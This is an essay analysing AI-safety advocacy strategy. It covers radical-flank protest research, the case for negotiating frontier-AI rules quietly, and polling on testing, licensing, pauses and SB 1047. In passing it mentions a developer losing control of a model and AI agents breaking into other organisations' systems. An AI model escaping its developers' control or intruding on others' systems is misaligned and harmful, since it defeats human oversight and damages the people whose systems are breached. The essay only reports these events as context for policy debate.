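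Researchers at Social Change Lab, led by Markus Ostarek, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to increase more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

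The survey had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit overlapped with the protests. The researchers think the summit explains why support for climate policies also rose. That rise was not positively linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil, and if anything the link was slightly negative. A campaign for an AI law needs support for the law itself, so extra goodwill towards a moderate organisation may not help much.

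Cathy Rogers, who works with Social Change Lab, gives a more hopeful example in Transformer. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. This made the group unpopular but greatly raised the profile of the issue, and more moderate groups then helped bring about real policy changes. This too is a case of radical tactics used for a moderate aim.

Other experiments found that extreme protests can hurt a movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how 8,001 French citizens reacted to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Its sample was nearly three times the size of Simpson and colleagues'. Compared with a control group, people who learned about the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of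 policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme protests, and support for a more moderate climate group did not increase.

Researchers disagree about whether extreme protest usually harms the cause itself. Willer and Feinberg found in six earlier experiments, summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, that it made people identify less with causes such as animal rights. But Joly, of the Free University of Berlin, found that obstructive climate protests were unpopular but did not significantly change support for the activists' goals. Nylund and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after studying 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

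The benefit to moderates isn't reliable either. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) showed invented news stories about peaceful and violent environmental groups to people in Britain and America. The contrast mainly helped the peaceful group in the British experiment, but mainly hurt the violent group in the American one. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found no effect on support for the peaceful group. That result is inconclusive because the sample was too small to reliably detect an effect unless it was more than three times as large as the one Simpson and colleagues had found.

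In a review of this research, Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and thought harm more likely when radicals use violence. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, which summarises the review, adds that moderates can benefit even if people dislike the radicals, as long as people understand the radicals' concerns and don't think their actions have crossed a moral line. A peaceful campaign for a pause could meet that condition, so it probably carries less risk of a backlash than blocking roads does. There is also less reason to expect it to help moderates, since most of the evidence for a benefit comes from disruptive action.

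There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI protests or pause demands. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that politicising AI reduced the potential for mobilisation. That is a warning for any public campaign on AI, whether its demands are strong or weak.

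Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey preferred mandatory standards to a ban, but a poll like this can't show that hearing about the ban made the standards more attractive. To test that, researchers would have to show some people a licensing bill alone and others the same bill next to a peaceful group's demand for a ban, then compare support for the bill.

### Whether moderates look separate

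Moderates can benefit from the contrast only if people can tell them apart from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues made this easy by describing two groups with different names, one straight after the other. They acknowledge that this may have favoured a positive result. They also note that opponents in real politics may deliberately link moderates with radicals, which could cancel or reverse the benefit.

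Leicht accepts that vocal activists can help moderates who look clearly distinct from them, but thinks this is very unlikely in AI safety. The same funders may well pay for both a protest movement and the policy organisations that talk to officials, so an opponent could link the two through their funding. According to Leicht, senior Trump administration officials were already watching AI safety funding in 2025 and readily dismissed advice they could trace to major funders. Most people also know so little about AI safety that a noisy protest could shape their entire view of it. In *The flood*, Leicht adds that the movement has few established political organisations and that the biggest networks keep gaining influence.

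The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* is an example of the attack Leicht predicted. The article portrays Humans First as a fake grassroots group that effective altruists built to infiltrate the right. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI safety or fund it.)

Violence makes separation harder still, because a group can disown an attacker much more easily than the ideas it shares with him. In 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat from a man who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a protest group. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Safety advocates also condemned a 2026 attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but Transformer linked the attacker's motive to the same writing about AI doom that had inspired Altman to found the company.

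The best reply to Leicht is that weak demands don't solve the funding problem. Humans First leads with popular concerns such as jobs and children, and The Dossier attacked it anyway. A group that openly asks for a ban at least can't be accused of hiding its aim. If shared funding makes groups vulnerable, the remedy is separate donors. PauseAI says it wants to bring in donors who wouldn't otherwise support AI safety, but it has also appealed to the existing field for money, so it could become less independent as it grows.

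Groups can also look separate by disagreeing in public. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US criticises people in AI safety who treat some AI companies as the "good guys", because PauseAI US sees every frontier company as part of the same dangerous race. A voter who heard that could easily tell PauseAI US from a policy group that works closely with Anthropic or OpenAI. An official who checks both groups' funding might be harder to convince that they are separate, and officials matter more to a detailed licensing bill than to a protest.

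## The case for keeping technical measures out of public debate

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would rather settle detailed measures with officials before the public takes much interest in them. Leicht began this argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* and set it out most fully in *Seductive Salience* (April 2026). The argument applies to measures that have to be exactly right to be useful. A popular campaign for such a measure lets people with other concerns shape the text, and demanding as much as possible encourages politicians to pass a crude version.

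### How public anger misses its target

Most of AI's effects are hard to trace. If AI speeds up drug discovery, patients may benefit years later without knowing that AI was involved, whereas everyone notices a round of layoffs. The risks that worry Leicht most, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, may give little warning before something goes badly wrong. He therefore expects voters to realise that AI is important without learning much about what it is doing.

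Politicians fill that gap with the causes they already campaign on. Sanders, who has long fought corporate power, came to advocate a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of big technology companies, began criticizing AI developers. According to Leicht, support for AI regulation will depend on how well AI fits the grievance of the moment and how strongly people feel about that grievance. If unemployment rose for an unrelated reason, voters might blame AI and demand action, even though the danger from frontier models hadn't changed. That demand could fade when the economy recovered, again without any change in the danger.

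The midterms fit Leicht's account fairly well, since the most common ads about Big Tech were about the cost of living and corruption. But some voters have followed the technical danger more closely than it would predict. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September meet-and-greet in suburban New Jersey where residents who had been reading about the Hugging Face incident asked their representative in Congress about data centers, but also about AI systems that keep improving themselves and take over the world. This was only one meeting, but it suggests that a frightening incident can direct public attention to the right problem.

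### Political force at the cost of precision

Strong public attention can help pass measures that would otherwise fail, but it also brings in more people who want a say in the wording. This matters less when a coalition only wants to stop something. Nashville artists and people who feared human extinction could help defeat a federal moratorium on state AI laws because they only had to agree to oppose it. A new law needs definitions, thresholds and exemptions, and Leicht thinks the same coalition agrees on little of that.

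A badly drafted law could be worse than none. In ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Leicht gives the example of strict rules on released models, which might lead companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. Thieves could still steal those models, or developers could lose control of them, as OpenAI did in that incident. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

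*Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, March 2026) applies the argument to a pause. Any coalition big enough to pass one would include people worried about jobs, wealth and the environment, groups that all have larger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe. Politicians would want a win before the presidential primaries, so they would probably pass a domestic halt and leave an international treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and a single country that refused to join a treaty could become the new centre of AI development.

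In the LessWrong post *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a pause advocate replied that some people who fear extinction would gladly accept the delay from a data center moratorium, even an incomplete one. A commenter pointed out that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also restricts chip exports to countries without comparable safeguards. Leicht had already discussed those export controls and thinks they don't go far enough, because supply chains can move and other countries already have chips.

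The earlier worked example shows what is at stake. Suppose a public campaign raises the chance of passing bill B, the licensing and compute-limit law, from 5% to 15%, but Congress may garble the bill along the way. Let p be the chance that a bill that passes is still intact. The quiet route is worth 1 unit (0.05 × 20), generously assuming that quiet negotiation never garbles anything. If a garbled version still does 2 units of good, the two routes are equal when

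0.15 × (20p + 2(1 − p)) = 1

which gives a p of about 26%. If a garbled version does 10 units of harm, the break-even point rises to about 56%. Two advocates could therefore agree on how often Congress garbles bills and still disagree about campaigning, because one thinks a garbled law is weak and the other thinks it is dangerous.

The assumption about quiet negotiation is also too optimistic. Officials worked out the US government's current arrangements for frontier models largely among themselves, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them. Leicht admits to ChinaTalk that the result is "over-indexed on cyber". Giving defenders early access to a model lets them fix their software before attackers can use the model, but early access would do little against a model that can design new pathogens, since nobody can stockpile vaccines for all of them.

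Officials have also acted bluntly. According to Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't cleanly separate foreign users from American ones, so the order shut both models down. Leicht attributes this kind of overreaction to the government's failure to build up expertise beforehand. That is a good reason to prepare early, but officials can do so whether or not the public is paying attention.

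### Fixed demands and borrowed crowds

Movements also find it hard to change their demands. Leicht argues that people join for specific demands and judge success by them, so a new demand can feel like a betrayal. The Leave campaign in Britain's EU referendum united people with very different motives behind one goal, but nobody could easily redirect them to another cause afterwards. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction that way.

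AI rules may need to change faster than road rules. A cap on training works well while developers improve their models mainly through larger training runs, but less well if they get the same gains by using more computing power when a model answers a question. A movement could deal with this by demanding a regulator that can update the rules, as the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill does. That gives the movement a fixed goal and leaves the technical details open, though it makes the movement depend on the regulator's judgement.

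Organising could also discredit support that already exists. A legislator who hears from 5,000 people cares less about their votes than about what their messages suggest about other voters. If a safety funder turns out to have paid for the organising, the messages are much weaker evidence of what other voters think. Leicht prefers narrow groups that credibly speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse imagery.

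The Dossier's attack on Humans First shows that opponents do make this accusation, but a legislator who distrusts a campaign can still look at polls. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A paid organiser can generate phone calls but would struggle to produce that result in five separate polls. However, the polls don't show which bill a legislator should support, and that decision is where a discredited campaign would do the most damage.

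### Which issues to keep quiet

Leicht sorts issues by whether they need public attention and whether a second-best policy would still help. If an issue will attract attention anyway, or can't progress without it, advocates should draft good policies early and get them to politicians before public pressure builds. But if a second-best policy would do more harm than good, advocates should try to reach a compromise while the issue is getting little public attention.

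Job loss needs public attention because Congress won't approve large-scale redistribution without it. Leicht expects even a small, local rise in unemployment to become a national story, so advocates need a better proposal ready than a token tax, which charges firms for the amount of AI processing they use. In the ChinaTalk interview, he objects that a firm that kept all its staff and gave them AI tools would pay the tax, while a firm that avoided AI would not. He prefers a higher corporate income tax, which raises money wherever the profits end up, and tentatively supports subsidies for hiring junior workers. Following his own advice, he wrote an essay with Dean Ball on what to do about AI and jobs, listed in the archive of his blog, *Threading the Needle*, under June 2026.

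Leicht would keep frontier safety rules out of public debate. He wants governments to start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a closely supervised market of independent auditors, and finally write "surgical" rules for whatever problems the auditors find. His opening measures are much the same as those of advocates who lead with popular policies, but he wants to win them without building a movement.

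The last step is the least developed. The pause advocate in *contra leicht on ai pauses* asks what happens if the audits show that only a global halt would make the risk acceptable. Leicht answers that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to choose the final rules. That is a fair reason not to pass a halt now, but it doesn't explain why nobody should draft one, especially since Leicht advises having a policy on jobs ready before the crisis.

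Negotiating treaties takes the most patience. The United States leads China in frontier AI, so it would give up an advantage by agreeing to a pause on frontier development alone. Leicht tells ChinaTalk that the United States would need something in return, such as limits on China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which inspectors would find extremely hard to verify. A president who had promised voters a quick deal would find it harder to hold out for such terms.

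Leicht concedes that the rule gives no clear answer when an issue needs both precision and public pressure. Frontier safety may be one of those issues. He thinks political groups can keep it out of public debate for a while by using their campaign money to steer politicians towards other topics. But his expectations about timing have not held up well. In the summer he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI got fairly little attention in the midterms, and candidates then ran ads about Big Tech in well over a hundred races. Still, the most common of those ads were about living costs and corruption, so there may still be room to work on frontier models outside public debate.

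### Why companies would compromise

One objection is that AI companies have no reason to accept regulation unless the public forces them to. Leicht replies that the threat of public anger can be enough to produce a deal, because compromise is in the companies' own interest. If they block every modest rule, safety advocates will turn to populists, and the eventual law will be much worse for the industry.

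However, a threat works only if somebody might carry it out, and Leicht asks funders not to pay for the movement that could do so. He could reply that the public will get angry anyway, but by his own account people will be angry about jobs or electricity prices, so a company that opposes safety testing has less reason to fear them. It could offer cheaper power to the towns around its data centers and still refuse the tests.

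In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies publicly called for slower frontier development, a change in the industry's position. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) sets out what a slowdown would require. The companies would need to agree on what a slower pace means and let independent evaluators examine their internal models and records. The government would need to allow the companies to coordinate and make the terms binding on any that refused. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had called for tools to control the pace, but President Trump wasn't interested and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

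Willing companies were therefore not enough without political will, which a public campaign is supposed to supply. The companies made their appeal in public, though, so this isn't a clean test of the quiet route. Officials made some progress in the following weeks. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the federal Super Intelligence Force had ordered a report on AI risks and started work on incident reporting. That resembles the start of Leicht's plan, but it came after months of news about AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems, so public alarm may have helped.

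### Who gets a seat at the table

Private bargaining may also favour whichever side has more money. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that organised business tends to win when voters aren't paying attention. Leicht answers that AI safety advocates have serious funding and good connections in Washington, unlike "scrappy NGOs" fighting big tobacco.

Recent fundraising supports that reply. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while safety groups had become a major source of election money. But election spending is most useful in public fights. In a private negotiation over testing rules, companies also have the models, the data and most of the people who understand them, so a legislator may have nobody else to ask.

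Some of the safety side's resources may not be independent of the AI industry either. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies. If so, a compromise negotiated in private could leave out people who have no stake in the industry, and they would struggle to tell whether the negotiators had represented them. A public hearing that put the text and the witnesses' interests on record would reduce that problem without a mass campaign.

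### The democratic objection

AI could affect everyone, including people who have never heard of the negotiations. Togelius (2025) argues in *Making AI Political* that a democratic society should discuss such matters openly, and that leaving the law unchanged is also a decision. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Leicht's view was typical of the safety community's "anti-politics".

Leicht admits that this objection worries him greatly. He replies that voters elect representatives to work on difficult problems and can then judge them on the results. He wants policymakers to be able to work with little public attention until at least the next presidential election, after which the public will have its say.

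Legislators pass many technical laws this way, and few people object. But voters can judge a record only if they know about it, and Leicht also wants political groups to spend money on keeping the subject out of campaigns, which goes further than letting representatives use their judgement. The delay is also harder to defend if AI is moving quickly, because a company could build something dangerous and irreversible before the election, when it would be too late for voters to correct the mistake. Leicht told Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and that he had no solution to it, and keeping the debate quiet would leave that gap in place.

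Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most policymakers, like most of the public, have never heard of the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Alfour devised the plan behind ControlAI's briefings for legislators, which show that a group can work through private meetings while making ambitious demands and explaining the reasons for them.

### Joining a movement that already exists

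Leicht and *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply that defends a pause, agree that an anti-AI movement will grow whatever safety advocates do. The reply argues that safety advocates should join the movement and steer it. Leicht objects that they could be strong enough to tie their cause to a bad policy but too weak to fix the policy. The reply considers that combination unlikely, and adds that "stop AI" is such an obvious idea that others would have proposed it anyway.

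The bills from Sanders and his allies give some evidence on whether safety advocates can steer popular proposals. The first, in March 2026, targeted data centers, which suited people angry about electricity costs. The later Sanders and Casar bill would halt advanced AI development itself. That is much closer to what safety advocates want, but their influence may not explain the change, and Congress could still garble the bill in the way Leicht fears.

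## What polls find about each AI measure

Recent polls only partly confirm the assumption that strong measures are unpopular. Mandatory testing and government approval are about as popular as lighter measures. A halt to AI development loses support mainly when people can choose another kind of regulation instead.

Many of the organisations behind these polls want stricter rules themselves. Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute to press for more oversight. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of its June survey. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects results from many pollsters, including an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which released the Statement on Superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

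Two university pollsters have less at stake. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The liability figure below comes from the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill on safety plans for very large models. The American Prospect covered that fight at the time.

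| Measure | Proposal in the question | Result | Date and sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies must tell the government, on request, how they trained AI that makes decisions about people | 74% in favour | July–August 2025, 1,202 US adults | Program for Public Consultation |
| Whistleblower protection | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 69% for, 14% against | June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | AI Policy Institute |
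| Liability | SB 1047, described as safety tests plus liability for catastrophic harm if a developer took too few precautions | 70% in favour | August 2024, Californians | AI Policy Institute, in The American Prospect |
| Mandatory testing | Developers of the most powerful systems must test them before release | 71% for, 13% against | June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | AI Policy Institute |
| Licensing | Safety standards, plus approval from a government board before deployment | 73% in favour | January 2025, Americans | AI Policy Institute for Transformer, in Public Citizen |
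| Compute limit | Nearest question: no new data centers in your community | 57% against 21% for data centers without AI rules; 38% against 47% for data centers with AI guardrails | June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% | September 2026, US adults | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Pause with a ban on superintelligence | The Sanders and Casar bill | 68% in favour | September 2026, US voters | Common Dreams |
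| Permanent ban | Never develop "expert-level AI" | 17% | October 2025, US adults | Future of Life Institute, in Public Citizen |

Support for the measures, from disclosure to licensing, ranges from 69% to 74%. The poll questions differ too much to rank the measures within that range. The disclosure question is about AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending, so it is weak evidence of how people view safety plans for frontier models. The liability question also covers testing, and it describes a rule under which developers pay only if they were careless, so support for strict liability could be lower.

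Some respondents counted in the licensing figure might have supported the safety standards and barely noticed the approval board. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 68% preferred a formal review process similar to the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred light-touch oversight. Neither question covered what would happen to a model that failed. Both were about releasing models, whereas the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill would require permits to develop them.

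Polls on data centers are only a rough guide to opinion on compute limits. A person can oppose a nearby data center because of noise or electricity prices and not mind if the company builds it in another state. Local opposition is growing quickly, though. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. The share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%.

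### How voters can both back a ban and reject it

Three results from the AI Policy Institute's June survey look hard to reconcile. In one, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. In the other two, the ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. (The survey called the option a ban, but it would last only until research had shown that more powerful systems would be safe, so it was really a pause.)

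The last two results make sense if most voters like mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. If each voter ranks the three options consistently, at most 21% like the ban best, because only 21% chose it over standards. At most 8% like no regulation best, for the same reason. The other 71% or so like standards best or aren't sure. Support for the ban is 42 points lower when the alternative is standards instead of no regulation, so about two-thirds of its support in the first pairing came from people who wanted some regulation and had no milder option.

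The 82% result is compatible with this because it sets a different condition. Someone can expect next year's models to be more powerful than today's but not smarter than humans, and be happy for companies to build them. The standards option also required guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so a voter who chose it could reasonably think it met the condition in the 82% statement.

Both parties followed the same pattern. Democrats preferred the ban to no regulation by 73% to 11%, and Republicans by 56% to 24%. Only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans preferred the ban to standards.

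Advocates of a pause therefore do best when the only alternative is leaving companies alone. They can point out that Congress has passed no standards, so for now the choice is between a pause and nothing. But opponents can propose standards and, on these figures, win over most of the people who would otherwise have backed the pause.

Those standards might also be much weaker than the ones in the survey, which required models to have guardrails against extreme risks, including bioweapons and loss of control. A company could propose a law that only requires publishing a plan and still call it mandatory standards. To show voters the difference, advocates would have to explain what the law requires companies to do.

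If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no developer can deliver the degree of control that the winning option offers. The survey didn't ask voters what they would want if companies couldn't meet the standards. The 82% result suggests many would want companies to wait.

A licensing bill could appeal to both majorities. Advocates could present it as a set of mandatory standards, and it would stop any company that couldn't meet them from going ahead. That would have much of the effect of a pause without asking voters to choose a ban. But this is only a guess about how voters would see it, because the AI Policy Institute didn't pair licensing with either standards or a ban.

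The data center questions show the same effect, but a local data center ban kept much more of its support than a ban on more powerful AI did. Support for the local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails, which 47% chose. Democrats split evenly, at 44% each, while Republicans chose guardrails by 54% to 29%. The guardrails could include worker retraining as well as safety rules, so part of their appeal may be unrelated to frontier models.

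### Testing and treaties in different words

In the same survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about government review of AI models in several ways. Support was 59% for the existing arrangement, in which the government works with companies to test models for national security risks, 65% for a formal review process under an executive order, and 71% for a bill that would require companies to run safety tests. Each question included arguments for and against.

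The bill, the proposal with the most legal force, was the most popular of the three. Democrats account for most of its lead over the existing arrangement. Among Democrats, 72% supported the bill and 56% the existing arrangement, while among Republicans the figures were 72% and 65%. Perhaps Democrats were reluctant to endorse anything the Trump administration was already doing.

Support for international rules depends more on how the question is worded. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a February survey of 2,509 adults, 77% favoured working towards a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. The AI Policy Institute found 55% support for working with other countries on shared safety standards, the lowest for any proposal it asked voters simply to support or oppose. Unlike the treaty question, its question included a warning that foreign governments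 could gain influence over American companies and that China might continue without restrictions.

At least half of the 22-point gap in support comes from how the two surveys handled undecided people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 19% weren't sure, while almost everyone in the Maryland survey picked a side. Opposition was similar, at 26% and 22%. Among people who gave an opinion, support was about 68% in the AI Policy Institute's survey and 78% in the Maryland survey. The warning about China may also have reduced support somewhat.

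### Slowing down or stopping

The independent polls of autumn 2026 all found that most Americans want AI companies to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

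Slowing AI development is more popular than stopping it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that more than half thought slowing down would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

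Quinnipiac's 30% is higher than the 21% who chose the ban over standards in June, but the polls asked different questions, so this doesn't show that support for a halt grew over the summer. Quinnipiac's version of a halt might end sooner, because a company could evaluate a model's safety without proving that the model is safe. Quinnipiac's alternative was also vaguer. It proposed slowing down without saying how, while the AI Policy Institute's standards named some duties.

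People can fear extinction from AI without supporting a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, more than twice the share who wanted companies to stop. One reason may be that people worry more about misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Testing and access controls are best suited to addressing misuse.

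The 68% support that Common Dreams reports for the Sanders and Casar bill may not be an exception. Some people might support the bill only for its new federal agency. Respondents also had no rival bill to choose, so the question was more like the AI Policy Institute's, which paired a ban with no regulation, than Quinnipiac's. Offering a standards bill from moderate Democrats as an alternative could change the result.

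Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence. But a voter could oppose that goal and still prefer testing to a halt on all models more powerful than today's.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Most of these polls are American, but a treaty would also need support elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of invented proposals with several features varied at random. Researchers then infer how much each feature matters from people's choices instead of asking them directly.

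The proposals differed in three ways: their aim (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would develop the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Each participant made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, the researchers described the benefits and risks of AI in that area at similar length.

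People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Since every choice has one winner and the two aims came up equally often, safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This preference was clear but much smaller than the margins in simple approval polls. It was still roughly four times as large as the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules.

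The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but that result could have been due to chance. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, while left-right ideology made no difference to which rules people preferred.

The results are less encouraging for a treaty. Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so the public is least keen on international regulation in the two countries whose agreement matters most. This also helps explain the American treaty polls, since people may approve of international rules when asked about them alone without preferring them to national ones.

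Lundgren and Tallberg didn't study limits on frontier models, and someone who wants safe policing software may have no view about a training cap. Their proposals also didn't include a price. The experiment is better evidence about broad priorities than about any particular measure, but it shows that people still prefer safety when they have to give up a proposal with other features they like.

### Support after hearing both sides

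Simple polls can overstate support because people may change their minds once opponents start campaigning. The Program for Public Consultation tested this in its 2025 survey by giving 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking for their decision. Experts on each side checked whether the material was accurate and the arguments were the strongest available.

After considering arguments on both sides, 79% of respondents wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Letting the government audit programs already in use had 78% support. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulating decision-making AI convincing. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against it convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation.

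These figures had barely changed since 2024, when 81% supported testing and 77% supported audits. In the February 2026 survey, which covered much the same proposals without a debate beforehand, 78% supported testing and 74% supported audits. The samples differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results show no sign that hearing the other side sharply reduces support for testing.

Frontier models might be a harder case. Testing a lending program for bias is easy to imagine, partly because many people have applied for a loan. People are less familiar with testing whether a model could escape its operators' control, so opponents might find it easier to raise doubts about whether regulators could do it. Real campaigns also rarely give each side equal time.

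### The rival polls on SB 1047

Polls on SB 1047 show how much a question's wording can change the result. In May 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the *California Likely Voter Survey*, which found 77% support, including 55% who strongly supported it. In August a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted found 28% in favour and 46% against.

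Adam Rosenblatt of the firm Bold Decision conducted the August poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The 1,005 likely voters first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The question included no argument for the bill and didn't mention safety.

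The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted its financial penalties. But the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which is more than the small startups in the question could usually afford. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the question "really badly biased".

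The AI Policy Institute's questions were fairer but still helped the bill. In its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from July, voters read about cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as critics' worries that the bill would hurt small and open-source developers. A vivid danger such as a biological weapon may be more persuasive than a worry about open-source software. The survey found 59% in favour and 20% against, and two more of the institute's surveys in August put support at 65% and 70%.

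After critics objected to these polls, the AI Policy Institute wrote a new one with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports its results from 1,018 likely California voters in September. The opening question described the bill's requirements and included arguments from both sides. 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This is probably the best single estimate, because an opponent helped write the question. It falls within the range of the institute's other polls and far from the Chamber's.

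But the supporters' lead in the joint poll shrank in later questions, from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. When voters considered a longer list of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they read who was on each side, including Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the result was 48% to 33%. These questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, so the drop may not be entirely due to people changing their minds. Still, a real campaign has plenty of arguments and famous names, so a 37-point lead would probably shrink during one.

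The two sides also disagreed about whether voters wanted California to act. Rosenblatt found that 51% thought the federal government was best placed to make AI policy, while 25% thought the states were. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal rules. These results are compatible, because someone who would rather have a federal law may still prefer a state law to none.

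The AI Policy Institute found the same thing nationally in June 2026. Half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar them from regulating it. The popularity of a federal bill that overrides state laws may therefore depend on whether it replaces them with strong rules or with nothing.

### Agreement bias, volunteer panels and missing costs

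Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. This agreement bias could inflate the AI Policy Institute's highest figures, since all three results above 80% came from questions that asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement. When the institute asked voters to support or oppose a proposal, support ranged from 55% to 71%. But the statements also left out the arguments against them, so either could explain the difference. To separate the two, the institute could have asked half the sample about the opposite statement, that companies should be free to build smarter-than-human AI before showing that they can control it.

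Agreement bias can't explain the whole result, because voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8% in a question that had no statement to agree with. The bias is more a reason to doubt the exact 82% and 86% figures than to doubt that most people want AI under control.

The AI Policy Institute, the Program for Public Consultation, and Lundgren and Tallberg all used online panels of people who sign up to take surveys. These volunteers may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting by age or education doesn't fix, and some click through without reading. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and the Program for Public Consultation removed people who made unlikely claims, such as having won an Olympic gold medal in the past week.

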